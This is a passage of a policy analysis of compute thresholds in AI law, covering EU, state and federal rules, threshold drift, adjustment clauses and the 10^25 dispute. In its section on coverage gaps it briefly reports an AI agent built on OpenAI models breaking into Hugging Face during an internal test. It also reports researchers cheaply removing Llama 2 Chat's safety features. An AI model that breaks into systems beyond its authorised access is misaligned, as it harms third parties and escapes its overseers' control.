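# Safeguards for keeping AI compute rules confined to frontier development

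## What compute rules are and how they can spread beyond the frontier

Compute rules are legal duties triggered by the amount of computing power someone uses, owns or rents. Since 2023, several governments have written rules that apply only to developers whose models pass a set amount of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that specialised chips perform to train a model. Engineers measure this total in FLOP, short for floating-point operations, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic step on a decimal number. The most common threshold is 10^26 FLOP. Drafters want these rules to cover only the frontier, meaning the most capable models at a given date. Whether a rule stays confined to the frontier depends on how they write it and how the price of computing changes afterwards.

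### Why lawmakers count operations

Developers can estimate a training run's compute in advance. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text), and then by six. A model with one trillion parameters and 17 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13, or 1.02 × 10^26 FLOP, so its developer knows before spending anything on the run that it will slightly exceed a 10^26 threshold. Nobody can predict nearly as precisely whether the finished model will be able to help someone build a weapon.

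Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold exempts nearly everyone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) says that buying 10^26 operations from a cloud provider would cost at least $100 million, which no university laboratory or start-up was going to spend. That lower bound is loose. A footnote in the paper assumes a chip with a peak speed of 990 trillion operations per second, running at 30% of that speed and renting for $5.60 an hour. On those assumptions, 10^26 operations would cost about $520 million, and $100 million would buy roughly 2 × 10^25, the paper's figure for GPT-4.

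The paper, by nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, gave four reasons why governments can act on compute more easily than on data or algorithms. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. Governments can keep chips from a buyer, whereas a published algorithm is available to everyone. Computing operations can be counted, and very few companies make the chips. Compute is still only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk.

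### The rules in December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created duties tied to training with, owning and renting out large amounts of compute. Developers who used more than 10^26 operations to train a model had to report to the Commerce Department, as did owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. The order also directed the department to require cloud companies to identify foreign customers who rented enough compute to train a 10^26-operation model. A cluster running at 10^20 operations per second would take a million seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the 10^26 threshold remained in use.

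California, New York and Illinois have since used the same figure. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), California requires larger developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, New York has added an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services, and Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits. A Utah bill with the 10^26 trigger died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote to oppose it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

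The main candidate for a federal rule is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. A second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its trigger in dollars of compute. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes its terms.

| Rule | Trigger | Whom it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
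|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market; crossing the line creates a presumption of "systemic risk" that a provider may contest | In force; duties began in August 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developers of such models, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in annual revenue | In force since January 2026 |
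| New York RAISE Act, as amended | More than 10^26 FLOP | Large developers, above $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 FLOP | Developers of such models | Enacted in 2026; audits begin in 2028 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10^26 FLOP, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences; separate triggers for clusters and cloud rental | Developers, cluster owners and cloud companies | Revoked in January 2025 |
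| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | More than 10^26 FLOP, counting later fine-tuning | Developers of such models, with two higher tiers set by revenue and AI spending | Introduced July 23, 2026; not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | More than $100 million of training compute at US cloud prices | Operators that earned at least $500 million from the system in the prior year | Introduced July 23, 2026; in committee |

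Congress passed no compute rule in November or the first days of December 2026. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote in December. Trahan instead published an outline of a revised version on November 19, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), citing Politico, wrote in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte had not signed on to her changes. Bills that have not passed by January 3, 2027, when a new Congress convenes, will lapse.

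*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* (Eastland) reports that leaders of both chambers of Congress agreed to attach three bills on chip exports to the annual defence package, which had not yet passed at the time. *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects* (Neenan, 2026) reports that on December 3 Trump signed a permitting law under which new data centres must plan to pay for the extra electricity demand they create or build their own supply. Neither the chip bills nor the permitting law places duties on a developer because of the size of a training run.

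The outcome for the FRONTIER Act could also affect the three state laws. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the original bill, from Rep. Trahan's office, lists all three as targets of the clause that would override state rules. Her November outline would let stricter state laws stand.

### Four routes outward

Threshold drift happens without anyone deciding to widen the rule, because the number in the law stays fixed while computing gets cheaper, so more people cross it. Suppose, for illustration, that the price of an operation falls by 30% a year. A training run that cost $520 million in early 2024 would then cost about $88 million after five years and $15 million after ten. A hypothetical university hospital that spends $15 million in 2034 training a model to read scans would have to file catastrophic-risk reports designed for the richest AI companies of 2025. With a trigger in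 dollars, like the $100 million one in the AI Kill Switch Act, the number of operations needed to reach it rises as computing gets cheaper.

The second route starts with evasion. Developers have reason to split a training run or move it abroad, and lawmakers have reason to respond. A recent example comes from US export controls rather than training rules. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on what Lau and colleagues describe as a loophole, through which Chinese developers rented restricted chips in overseas data centres. The rule extended a control on chip sales to some rentals. Closing such a gap becomes a problem when the new rule covers much more than the evasion it targets. For example, a legislature that wanted to stop developers from splitting a run among shell companies might add together the compute of all firms with a common investor. A ten-person start-up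 would then be assigned the total compute of its venture fund's whole portfolio.

Data collected under a compute rule can be put to other uses even when the list of regulated companies stays the same. The rule produces records of who trained what and where, and sometimes of who rented the chips. Sastry and colleagues warned that concentrating this information could attract bad actors. Officials doing lawful work might also want the records for a different purpose. For instance, a commerce ministry could collect the names of large cloud customers to find unreported training runs, and three years later the tax authority could search the same file for undeclared income.

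The fourth route is renewal and amendment, because legislators can add provisions when a law returns to them. Within four months of the FRONTIER Act's introduction, there was a revised version that would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. These additions may be justified, and they would put more duties on frontier developers without covering anyone new. But the same procedure can also widen coverage. If a compute rule came up for renewal a month after a scandal over faked videos of a candidate, legislators might extend it to image generators of any size.

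The different ways compute rules can spread need different remedies. Raising a compute threshold on a schedule addresses cheaper computing, but it does not stop one agency from passing a file to another.

### The guardrails of Sastry and colleagues

Section 5.B of the 2024 paper gave the first systematic list of safeguards. The paper raises concerns about privacy, leaked commercial secrets and concentrated state power as well as scope, and it does not present the list as complete. Later laws and bills contain much of what it proposed, though this does not prove that their drafters used the paper.

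Their first recommendation was to exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They estimated that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, so a rule confined to them would leave almost all computing unaffected. Every rule in the table makes a similar exclusion by setting a high threshold. Executive Order 14110 did so before the paper appeared, and they cite it as an example. They also recognised that the boundary could become less clear if developers learned to train large models on many linked gaming chips.

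Lawmakers have adopted less of the next guardrail, which concerns privacy. The paper proposed that cloud companies check the identities only of customers who directly buy very large amounts of compute. It also proposed that researchers develop hardware that reveals to a regulator only whether a computation complied with the rules, perhaps in a single bit. The FRONTIER Act provides for redactions and a secure channel for submitting reports, but these chiefly protect developers' trade secrets and public security. Because the bill mainly collects information from developers about their own models, it puts cloud customers' privacy at less risk than the executive order did.

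The paper also recommends reserving advance controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards. For ordinary harms, it notes, policymakers have often preferred to impose a fine or a tax once the damage is done. The federal bill closely follows this reasoning. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a foreseeable and material risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend work on a model only after finding that such a risk was present or impending. According to Rep. Trahan's office, the limit would be 45 days for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, renewable only on a new finding.

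Thresholds go out of date, so the fourth guardrail is a review at least once a year. According to the paper, a control can become too loose as well as too strict. California's law calls for yearly recommendations from a state department on the law's definitions, starting in 2027. The FRONTIER Act only partly meets the guardrail. It orders a review of its thresholds every two years, and the official in charge could raise them to account for cheaper computing, but only Congress could lower them if smaller models turn out to be dangerous.

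The five guardrails, which do not include an expiry date, end with substantive and procedural safeguards, set in statute if possible. Substantive safeguards would limit which controls a regulator may impose, what information it may demand and from whom. Procedural safeguards include public comment on draft rules, judicial review, internal inspectors general, published reports and whistleblower protections. The federal bill provides for public comment, court review of emergency orders and regular reports to Congress. It lacks the whistleblower protections in the earlier draft it was based on, an omission criticized in the forum post *Congress moves at tech pace*. California's law includes such protections.

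### The opposite error, and two tests

A rule can also be so well confined that it misses the models that prompted it. Sastry and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level but took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, less than a two-hundredth of their figure for GPT-4. A model trained with similar compute to design pathogens would fall a thousandfold below a 10^26 threshold. Executive Order 14110 had a lower threshold for biological models for this reason, but the FRONTIER Act has none. Compute rules can also miss cheap changes made after training. Researchers with $200 and a single chip removed the safety features of Meta's Llama 2 Chat model.

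Each year, better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given capability, while the compute needed to reach the frontier rises. A fixed threshold can therefore apply to a hospital that isn't developing frontier AI in 2034, while missing a small model that can do what only the largest models could do in 2024.

A model can also fall outside a compute rule because of conditions other than the compute figure. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems offered to third parties and incidents outside structured testing. But the breach began inside an internal test and involved an unreleased model, as Broadband Breakfast points out, so the bill as written might well not have covered it.

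Two questions apply to every safeguard: who does the rule cover that does not present the risk it was written for, and who presents that risk but is not covered? The FRONTIER Act directs its regulator to apply nearly the same tests when setting thresholds. "The risk" means the harm named in the law, so a rule about mass casualties does not fail because it ignores a biased hiring tool.

Compute rules can cover developers they shouldn't or miss developers they should, and most safeguards against one error make the other somewhat more likely. Doubling a threshold from 10^26 to 2 × 10^26 exempts a hospital whose model falls between the two figures, but also every other developer in that range, whatever their models can do. Counting the developers affected won't settle whether the change is worthwhile, because the two errors have different consequences. A wrongly covered hospital pays for lawyers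 and paperwork every year, and this cost can be estimated fairly well. Missing a developer usually does no harm, but might very occasionally do more harm than all the paperwork put together.

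## Setting the compute threshold and keeping it at the frontier

Anyone drafting a compute rule has to choose a threshold, then decide who may change it and what happens if nobody does. Public debate is mostly about the threshold itself. But *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that developers have raised the compute behind the largest models four- or fivefold a year over the past decade. At that pace, a threshold that matches the frontier when a law passes will be at least sixty times below it three years later, unless someone raises it.

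### The starting number

In 2023 the largest model in Kumar and Manning's data was Google's Gemini Ultra, at about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. President Biden's threshold of 10^26 was twice as high, so at first it covered no model in that data. The EU chose 10^25, a tenth of the American threshold and a fifth of Gemini Ultra's total. By April 2025 about 30 publicly available models had passed the EU threshold and two had passed the American one.

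Setting the initial threshold above the frontier gives a new regulator time to hire staff and write forms before the first report arrives, but it assumes that every existing model is safe enough to leave alone. Setting it below the frontier avoids that assumption, but the regulator then spends much of its time on models that the public has already used for a year or more. The added workload depends on the duties. Thirty models would create little work if each required only a two-page notice, but they could keep a small agency busy all year if each required an outside audit and a licence.

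*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) argues that compute should serve only as an initial filter for identifying which developers to scrutinize, not as the basis for deciding which precautions they must take. A developer who crosses the threshold would have to notify the government and examine the model's risks, and the results would help decide which precautions the law then requires. The law could require some precautions from the start, provided that the developer could drop them if they turned out to be unnecessary.

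They concede that other measures track risk more closely. The trouble is that a filter has to work early. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, or count its users before release, whereas its compute is roughly known in advance, and a cloud company can confirm the total without learning how the model works. The filter is also fairly hard to cheat. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the line will, using the same methods, end up with a weaker model. (The words "using the same methods" will matter below.)

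A compute threshold also needs a way to exempt models it catches by mistake. The EU AI Act requires a provider to notify the European Commission when its model passes 10^25 operations, but Article 52(2) lets the provider argue in that notification that the model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. For example, a firm that used 2 × 10^25 operations to train a language model almost entirely for translation could send the Commission test results showing that the model can't write working attack code or give useful laboratory advice. The firm must persuade the Commission, which may accept or reject the argument.

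The Act also lets the Commission designate a model below the 10^25 FLOP threshold if its capabilities match those of models above it. Because officials can make exceptions in both directions, a somewhat inaccurate threshold doesn't decide every case. But a firm seeking an exemption can't know beforehand whether officials will agree, and the word "exceptionally" suggests that most requests should fail.

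The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model contains neither provision. A general-purpose model counts as a frontier model if, and only if, it took more than 10^26 operations, regardless of its test results. The bill reserves its heavier duties for companies above certain sizes, but which models it covers depends heavily on the compute threshold, and therefore on the clause for changing it.

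### Who can change it

Legislators have tried or proposed several ways to keep a threshold current. They differ most in what happens when nobody does anything.

| Method | Example | Who has to act | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator may move the number up or down | EU AI Act, Article 51(3) | European Commission | 10^25 stays |
| Regulator may only raise it | FRONTIER Act, section 3(f) | An under secretary of commerce | 10^26 stays |
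| Agency recommends, legislature amends | California SB 53 | Department of Technology, then the legislature | 10^26 stays |
| Regulator proposes, Congress approves | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Secretary of Energy, then Congress | 10^26 stays |
| Cost condition | California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Nobody | The compute needed to meet it rises as prices fall |
| Frontier-relative threshold | No law in the table in the first section | Someone must publish the size of the largest run | The number follows the largest run |

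Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend the EU threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, for reasons such as better algorithms and more efficient hardware. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold without new legislation by adopting a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of member states objects within a few months. In early December 2026, sixteen months after the duties began, the threshold was still 10^25.

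In California, the Department of Technology makes yearly recommendations on SB 53, but they take effect only if the legislature passes a bill. The department is supposed to favour definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders can verify, two of the properties Heim and Koessler praise in compute.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal went further in the same direction. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would make developers disclose information about advanced systems to the government. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building superhuman AI, welcomed the plan in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) as a foundation for managing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the regulator could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress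 approved. An official therefore could not unilaterally widen the law to cover every start-up or narrow it until it covered nothing. However, every revision would need a vote in Congress, which has not yet passed any compute rule.

A cost condition needs no vote to stay current. SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train at market prices for cloud computing. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the compute figure, while the dollar figure would have risen with inflation. The hypothetical hospital that spends $15 million on a model in 2034 would not meet the cost condition, however many operations it could buy for that amount.

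A cost condition adjusts for cheaper computing but not for growth in the largest training runs. If computing gets 30% cheaper each year, $100 million buys about twice as many operations after two years. If the largest run grows fivefold a year, it is 25 times larger by then. Relative to that run, the cost threshold is about a twelfth of what it was. It still exempts people with little money, but it also continues to cover well-funded companies far behind the leaders.

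The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, an export control that the Trump administration rescinded that May, linked its threshold to open models instead. The rule restricted the export of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted models whose weights anyone could download, and closed models less powerful than the best of these. This makes sense for an export control, because withholding a closed model from foreign buyers achieves little if they can download a better one for free. The same exemption is harder to justify in a safety rule, because a dangerous open model is no reason to stop testing a closed one that is nearly as dangerous, and a single company could raise the threshold for all its competitors by publishing its model's weights.

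### Section 3(f) of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act makes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security responsible for updating its thresholds. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, this official "may by regulation increase" the compute and company-size thresholds. Another paragraph says the official "shall set" each threshold at the level best calculated to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and leave out those that don't. The official must review the thresholds every two years and, after each review, publish a decision on whether an increase is warranted and why. A new threshold takes effect no sooner than 180 days after its final version is published.

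The verbs "shall" and "may" support opposite readings of the bill. A developer who thought the threshold had become absurdly low could point to "shall set" and argue that the official was obliged to raise it. The official could reply that "may" leaves the matter to her judgment, and that the bill requires her only to review the threshold and explain her decision. Critics could challenge her published reasons, and perhaps a court could examine them, but the threshold would stay at 10^26 in the meantime. An official who is overworked, or who likes having more companies to supervise, can let the rule spread to developers behind the frontier by finding every two years that no increase is warranted.

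The official must take better algorithms into account, and those are a reason to lower the threshold, but only Congress could lower it below 10^26. It is also unclear whether she could reverse her own increase, though one sentence in the bill could settle this. Suppose she raises the threshold to 10^27 and then learns that models at 5 × 10^26 can help to make weapons. A new regulation at 5 × 10^26 would still be an increase over the figure in the statute, so perhaps she may issue it. But the review covers only whether an increase is warranted, so a developer whose model falls between the two figures would have a decent argument that she may not.

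The 180-day delay is also odd. Delays like this give people time to prepare for new burdens, but a higher threshold adds none. A developer that the official has just found not to present the risk would have to keep complying for another half year. The delay would make sense if the clause also allowed the threshold to fall.

The time needed to update the threshold makes the drift worse. If the bill became law in early 2027 and the official completed her first review in early 2029, a frontier growing fivefold a year would be 25 times larger by then. She would still have to propose a regulation and take public comments, and in the 180 days after the final text the frontier would more than double again. A threshold that matched the frontier when she chose it would be out of date before it took effect, so she would have to set it for where she expected the frontier to be.

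A drafter could reverse the default so that the threshold rises unless an official acts. For instance, the statute could double the threshold every January unless the official publishes a finding, based on test results, that models between the old and new thresholds present catastrophic risk. Keeping those models' developers covered would then require evidence. This suits a law with heavy duties, where wrongly covering a developer imposes a large burden. For a law that requires only a notice and some tests, the present default is easier to defend, because a missed review leaves a few companies with unnecessary paperwork, whereas under the reversed default it could release a dangerous model from scrutiny.

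### Tying the number to the largest run

A frontier-relative threshold changes without an official's decision. It usually covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning compared frontier-relative and fixed thresholds by forecasting how many models each would cover up to 2028.

The forecast uses 296 entries, from 2017 to 2023, in a database of notable models kept by Epoch AI, a research group. It leaves out 2024 because recent models reach the database some months late. It first projects the total compute available for AI, with a median growth of about 4.1 times a year. That figure is a weighted average of 6.3, the growth of total training compute in the database, and 3.4, from a separate analysis of chip supply, which has three times the weight. The forecast then assumes that 40% of this compute will go into training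 publicly released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. Finally, it divides the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen since 2017, drawing the uncertain quantities at random many times to get a range of outcomes.

| Models covered | Median forecast | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25, total by the end of 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26, total by the end of 2028 | 81 | 45–148 |
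| Within a factor of ten of the largest run, each year from 2025 to 2028 | 14–16 | 6–35 |

The first two rows are running totals and the last is a yearly count, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. Fifteen models a year for four years makes about 60, not far below the 81 above 10^26. The main difference is that the number of new models passing a fixed threshold grows each year, while the number near the frontier hardly changes.

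Their figures for 2023 show why. Models within a factor of ten of Gemini Ultra used about 1.22 × 10^26 operations in total, 90% of all training compute in the data. That is enough for two or three models of Gemini Ultra's size, or about 24 models a tenth as large. If every developer has ten times as much compute the following year and divides it in the same way, every model will be ten times larger. The number of models within a factor of ten of the largest will stay the same, but the number above 10^25 operations will rise steeply.

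The forecast could be too low or too high. The database only includes models that are highly cited, expensive, widely used, historically important or the best at something, so it misses many smaller ones, and Kumar and Manning say their medians tend to be too low. But they also count models released anywhere, including those that neither American nor European law would reach. And one company may release five models in a year, so 165 models could mean far fewer than 165 companies filing paperwork. The predicted rise in the number of models above a fixed threshold seems more reliable than the specific figures, because only a sharp change in how developers use their compute would prevent it.

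To see how quickly the two kinds of threshold diverge, suppose the largest training run in September 2025 took 5 × 10^26 operations and that this figure grows fivefold a year.

| Date | Largest run | Threshold at one tenth | A fixed 10^26 as a share of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 5 × 10^25 | 1/5 |
| September 2026 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1/25 |
| September 2027 | 1.25 × 10^28 | 1.25 × 10^27 | 1/125 |

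In the first row, the one-tenth rule is stricter than the fixed 10^26 rule. Its threshold passes 10^26 about five months later, when the largest run reaches 10^27. By September 2027, it exempts developers with twelve times the compute that the fixed rule allows.

The frontier may be growing more slowly than this. In early December 2026, EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOPs. If that is right, a one-tenth rule would now set the threshold at about 10^26. The American threshold still matches that, while the EU's 10^25 is ten times too low.

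A frontier-relative threshold requires the regulator to know the size of the largest training runs, which companies often keep secret. The regulator would need the power to demand these figures or would have to rely on outside estimates. A moving threshold would also make it hard for developers to plan, because a run that is above the line when it begins could be below it when it ends. The regulator could fix that by publishing one number each January for all runs that start that year.

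A harder problem arises if one company trains a model with twenty times the compute of anybody else's. All its rivals would fall below one tenth of the largest run, so the rule would immediately stop covering them, although their models would be just as dangerous as before. A statute could prevent this by limiting how far the threshold can rise in a year. The method also fails if the largest runs stop growing while computing keeps getting cheaper, because the threshold would stay the same and more developers would reach it every year, just as with a fixed threshold.

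### Better algorithms pull the other way

All this assumes that the threshold should rise, but there is also a strong argument that it should fall, and critics of compute rules sometimes confuse the two. *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*, from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, objected that algorithms improve, computing gets cheaper, and models far below 10^26 will soon match those above it, so the threshold "would quickly expand to cover many more models". Cheaper computing does have that effect. Better algorithms have the reverse effect, because a developer who can get the same capability from a tenth of the compute is no longer covered by the rule.

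Heim and Koessler give reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it, and don't claim to know which should prevail. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it. Regulators should raise it if they learn that the models just above it are harmless, and might also raise it if more and more poorly funded developers are reaching it. Heim and Koessler add that the right choice depends on how many people want to misuse AI and how well society can defend itself.

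A threshold that tracks a fixed capability soon differs widely from one that tracks the frontier. Suppose, as an illustration, that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. To keep covering whatever 10^26 could do at the start, a drafter would have to lower the threshold from 10^26 to about 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. To stay at the same distance from a frontier growing fivefold a year, the drafter would instead have to raise it to 2.5 × 10^27, which is 225 times as high.

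In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that its reasoning model R1 performed about as well on tests of mathematics and coding as OpenAI's o1, then among the strongest models available. R1 was built on an earlier model that used 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. R1 shows that a model can be near the frontier in important skills while using much less training compute than frontier models. It doesn't prove that a catastrophic model could be trained below the American threshold of 10^26, because such tests don't measure whether a model can help to make a weapon.

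R1 also illustrates two reasons why the proxy has weakened. First, it reasons at length before answering, and the compute used for this doesn't count toward its training total. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue more generally in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that a system's capabilities and risks increasingly come from the computing power used to run it and the software built around the model. Second, developers can use distillation, which means training a small model on the answers of a larger one. DeepSeek did this with R1 and reported that one of the resulting models, with only 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's smaller reasoning model, o1-mini, on most of its tests. A developer who distils someone else's model gets some of the benefit of the large training run without using the compute that would trigger the law. Anthropic (2026), the developer of the Claude models,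 treats unauthorised distillation as a security problem in its Advanced AI Framework and wants companies to watch for it and report it to the government.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that thresholds based on a model's characteristics may go out of date quickly and that regulators will struggle to update them. They would instead regulate the large companies, regardless of their models' characteristics. Heim and Koessler were less concerned in 2024 because they expected better algorithms to weaken the link between compute and risk gradually, leaving time to adjust. But they also reported estimates that improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as five to twenty times more training compute, which is a large correction for a threshold that is updated only every two years.

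A law could lower its threshold for a while as dangerous capabilities come to require less compute. But if the compute needed fell to a third of its previous level each year and the price of an operation fell by 30%, a training run at the threshold would cost less than a quarter as much each year. A law that began with runs costing $520 million would after four years cover runs costing about $1.5 million. It would then regulate university departments and much of the software industry, and would no longer be confined to the frontier. A legislature might decide that the danger justifies this, but it should do so openly in a new law, not through an adjustment clause.

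Whether to raise or lower the threshold also depends on why the law singled out large models. If legislators are worried about abilities no model has shown before, the threshold should rise with the frontier, because the largest models are usually the first to show a new ability. If they are worried about one known ability, such as designing a pathogen, the threshold should not rise, because a model with that ability is as dangerous in 2028 as in 2026, however little compute it took to train.

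Testing at the frontier also gives warning of the known danger. Under the same assumed rate of improvement, an ability first found in a model trained with 10^27 operations would be possible in a 10^26 model about two years later. Governments could use the two years to screen orders for synthetic DNA or repair vulnerable software. Anthropic's framework similarly proposes public investment in such defences, which are meant to work wherever the capability comes from, alongside duties for developers. The warning is much shorter if someone distils the large model or steals its weights.

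### The dispute over 10^25

In October 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress (Stanciuc, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, 2026). A day later David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked the draft for treating models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier models. He wrote in a post that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that as written it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He returned to the subject on November 30, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the government to have power to halt dangerous models, among other measures (The Business Times, *‘Beyond our control’*). Sacks argued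 that large laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than small firms, so a threshold a hundred times below the frontier would help the companies it was supposed to restrain.

A threshold fixed at 10^25 operations is likely to cover models behind the frontier as compute gets cheaper. If prices fall by 30% a year, the cost of 10^25 operations will drop from about $52 million in early 2024 to $9 million in early 2029 and $1.5 million in early 2034. Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that about twice as many models will have passed 10^25 operations as 10^26 by the end of 2028.

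The framework Anthropic published in June adds a financial test to the compute threshold. It covers a developer only if it trains models above 10^25 FLOP and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters the draft bill represents the framework's proposals. The law firm Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the rules as reaching only the largest developers, though it attributes the two financial conditions to the framework and not to the draft.

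If the bill keeps its revenue and spending conditions, Sacks's prediction is wrong. A start-up with $20 million in revenue could train a model using 10^26 operations and have no obligations under the bill. As computing gets cheaper, the financial conditions will increasingly determine who is covered, because more companies will meet the compute threshold. For a company that spends a billion dollars a year on AI research, a run of 10^25 operations is already a minor expense. The lower threshold mostly adds big companies that train middling models, such as a hypothetical carmaker with a large research budget and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. If Congress dropped the financial conditions before passing the bill, Sacks would be right. His objection fits the EU AI Act better, since that law applies the same 10^25 threshold with no minimum revenue or spending.

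The argument for the lower threshold is that algorithms will improve. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, a threshold of 10^25 instead of 10^26 would still cover models as capable as the original 10^26 ones for about two years. Anthropic's framework says that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

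Anthropic's public replies mostly did not address the compute threshold. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, answered four other criticisms of the draft in a statement that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in his newsletter, thezvi. They concerned overriding state laws, blocking models, the number of deaths or dollars that counts as a catastrophe, and the lessons of the summer's security incidents. Amodei came closest to an answer in August, in an earlier exchange reported in Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). He said that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the frontier companies and favour smaller competitors, often by exempting firms below a certain revenue or level of spending.

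Sacks's word "eventually" raises the question of who could correct the draft's compute threshold later. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed California's SB 53, it wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as technology advanced, and its June framework called for an agency to review the coverage criteria every year. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted in Mowshowitz's first post on the leak at thezvi, found rulemaking "almost nonexistent" in the draft compared with the FRONTIER Act. If that extends to the threshold, only Congress could raise or lower it from 10^25.

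Bullock could see a reason for such restraint, since a president who disliked a particular AI company might abuse broad rulemaking powers. But a statute could raise the threshold over time without giving any official a choice, either by scheduling increases or by tying the threshold to the largest reported training run.

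## What happened to thresholds that were not indexed

Legislation usually sets fixed thresholds, and many are now decades old. The four in the first table are American and stated in dollars. Inflation and rising incomes erode them far more slowly than cheaper computing erodes a compute threshold, but the dollar thresholds have been eroding for much longer.

| Threshold | Original figure | Early reach | Later reach | Correction |
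|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum tax on high incomes | First $30,000 of certain tax breaks exempt (1969) | About 20,000 taxpayers in 1970 | About 4 million in 2011; about 30 million due to pay for 2012 | Indexed in January 2013 |
| Bank reports on cash transactions | $10,000 (1972) | 12.9 million reports in fiscal 2002 | 20.9 million reports in fiscal 2023 | None |
| Income tax on Social Security benefits | Income of $25,000, or $32,000 for a couple (1983) | Fewer than one recipient in ten | About half of recipients | None |
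| "Accredited investor" test | Income of $200,000 or wealth of $1 million (1982) | Under 2% of households | 18.5% of households in 2022 | Home excluded from wealth in 2010 |

### The alternative minimum tax

In January 1969 the outgoing Treasury secretary, Joseph Barr, told Congress that 155 people with incomes above $200,000 had paid no federal income tax in a recent year. They had legally used deductions that Congress had written. Later that year Congress imposed an extra 10% tax on certain tax breaks, with the first $30,000 exempt.

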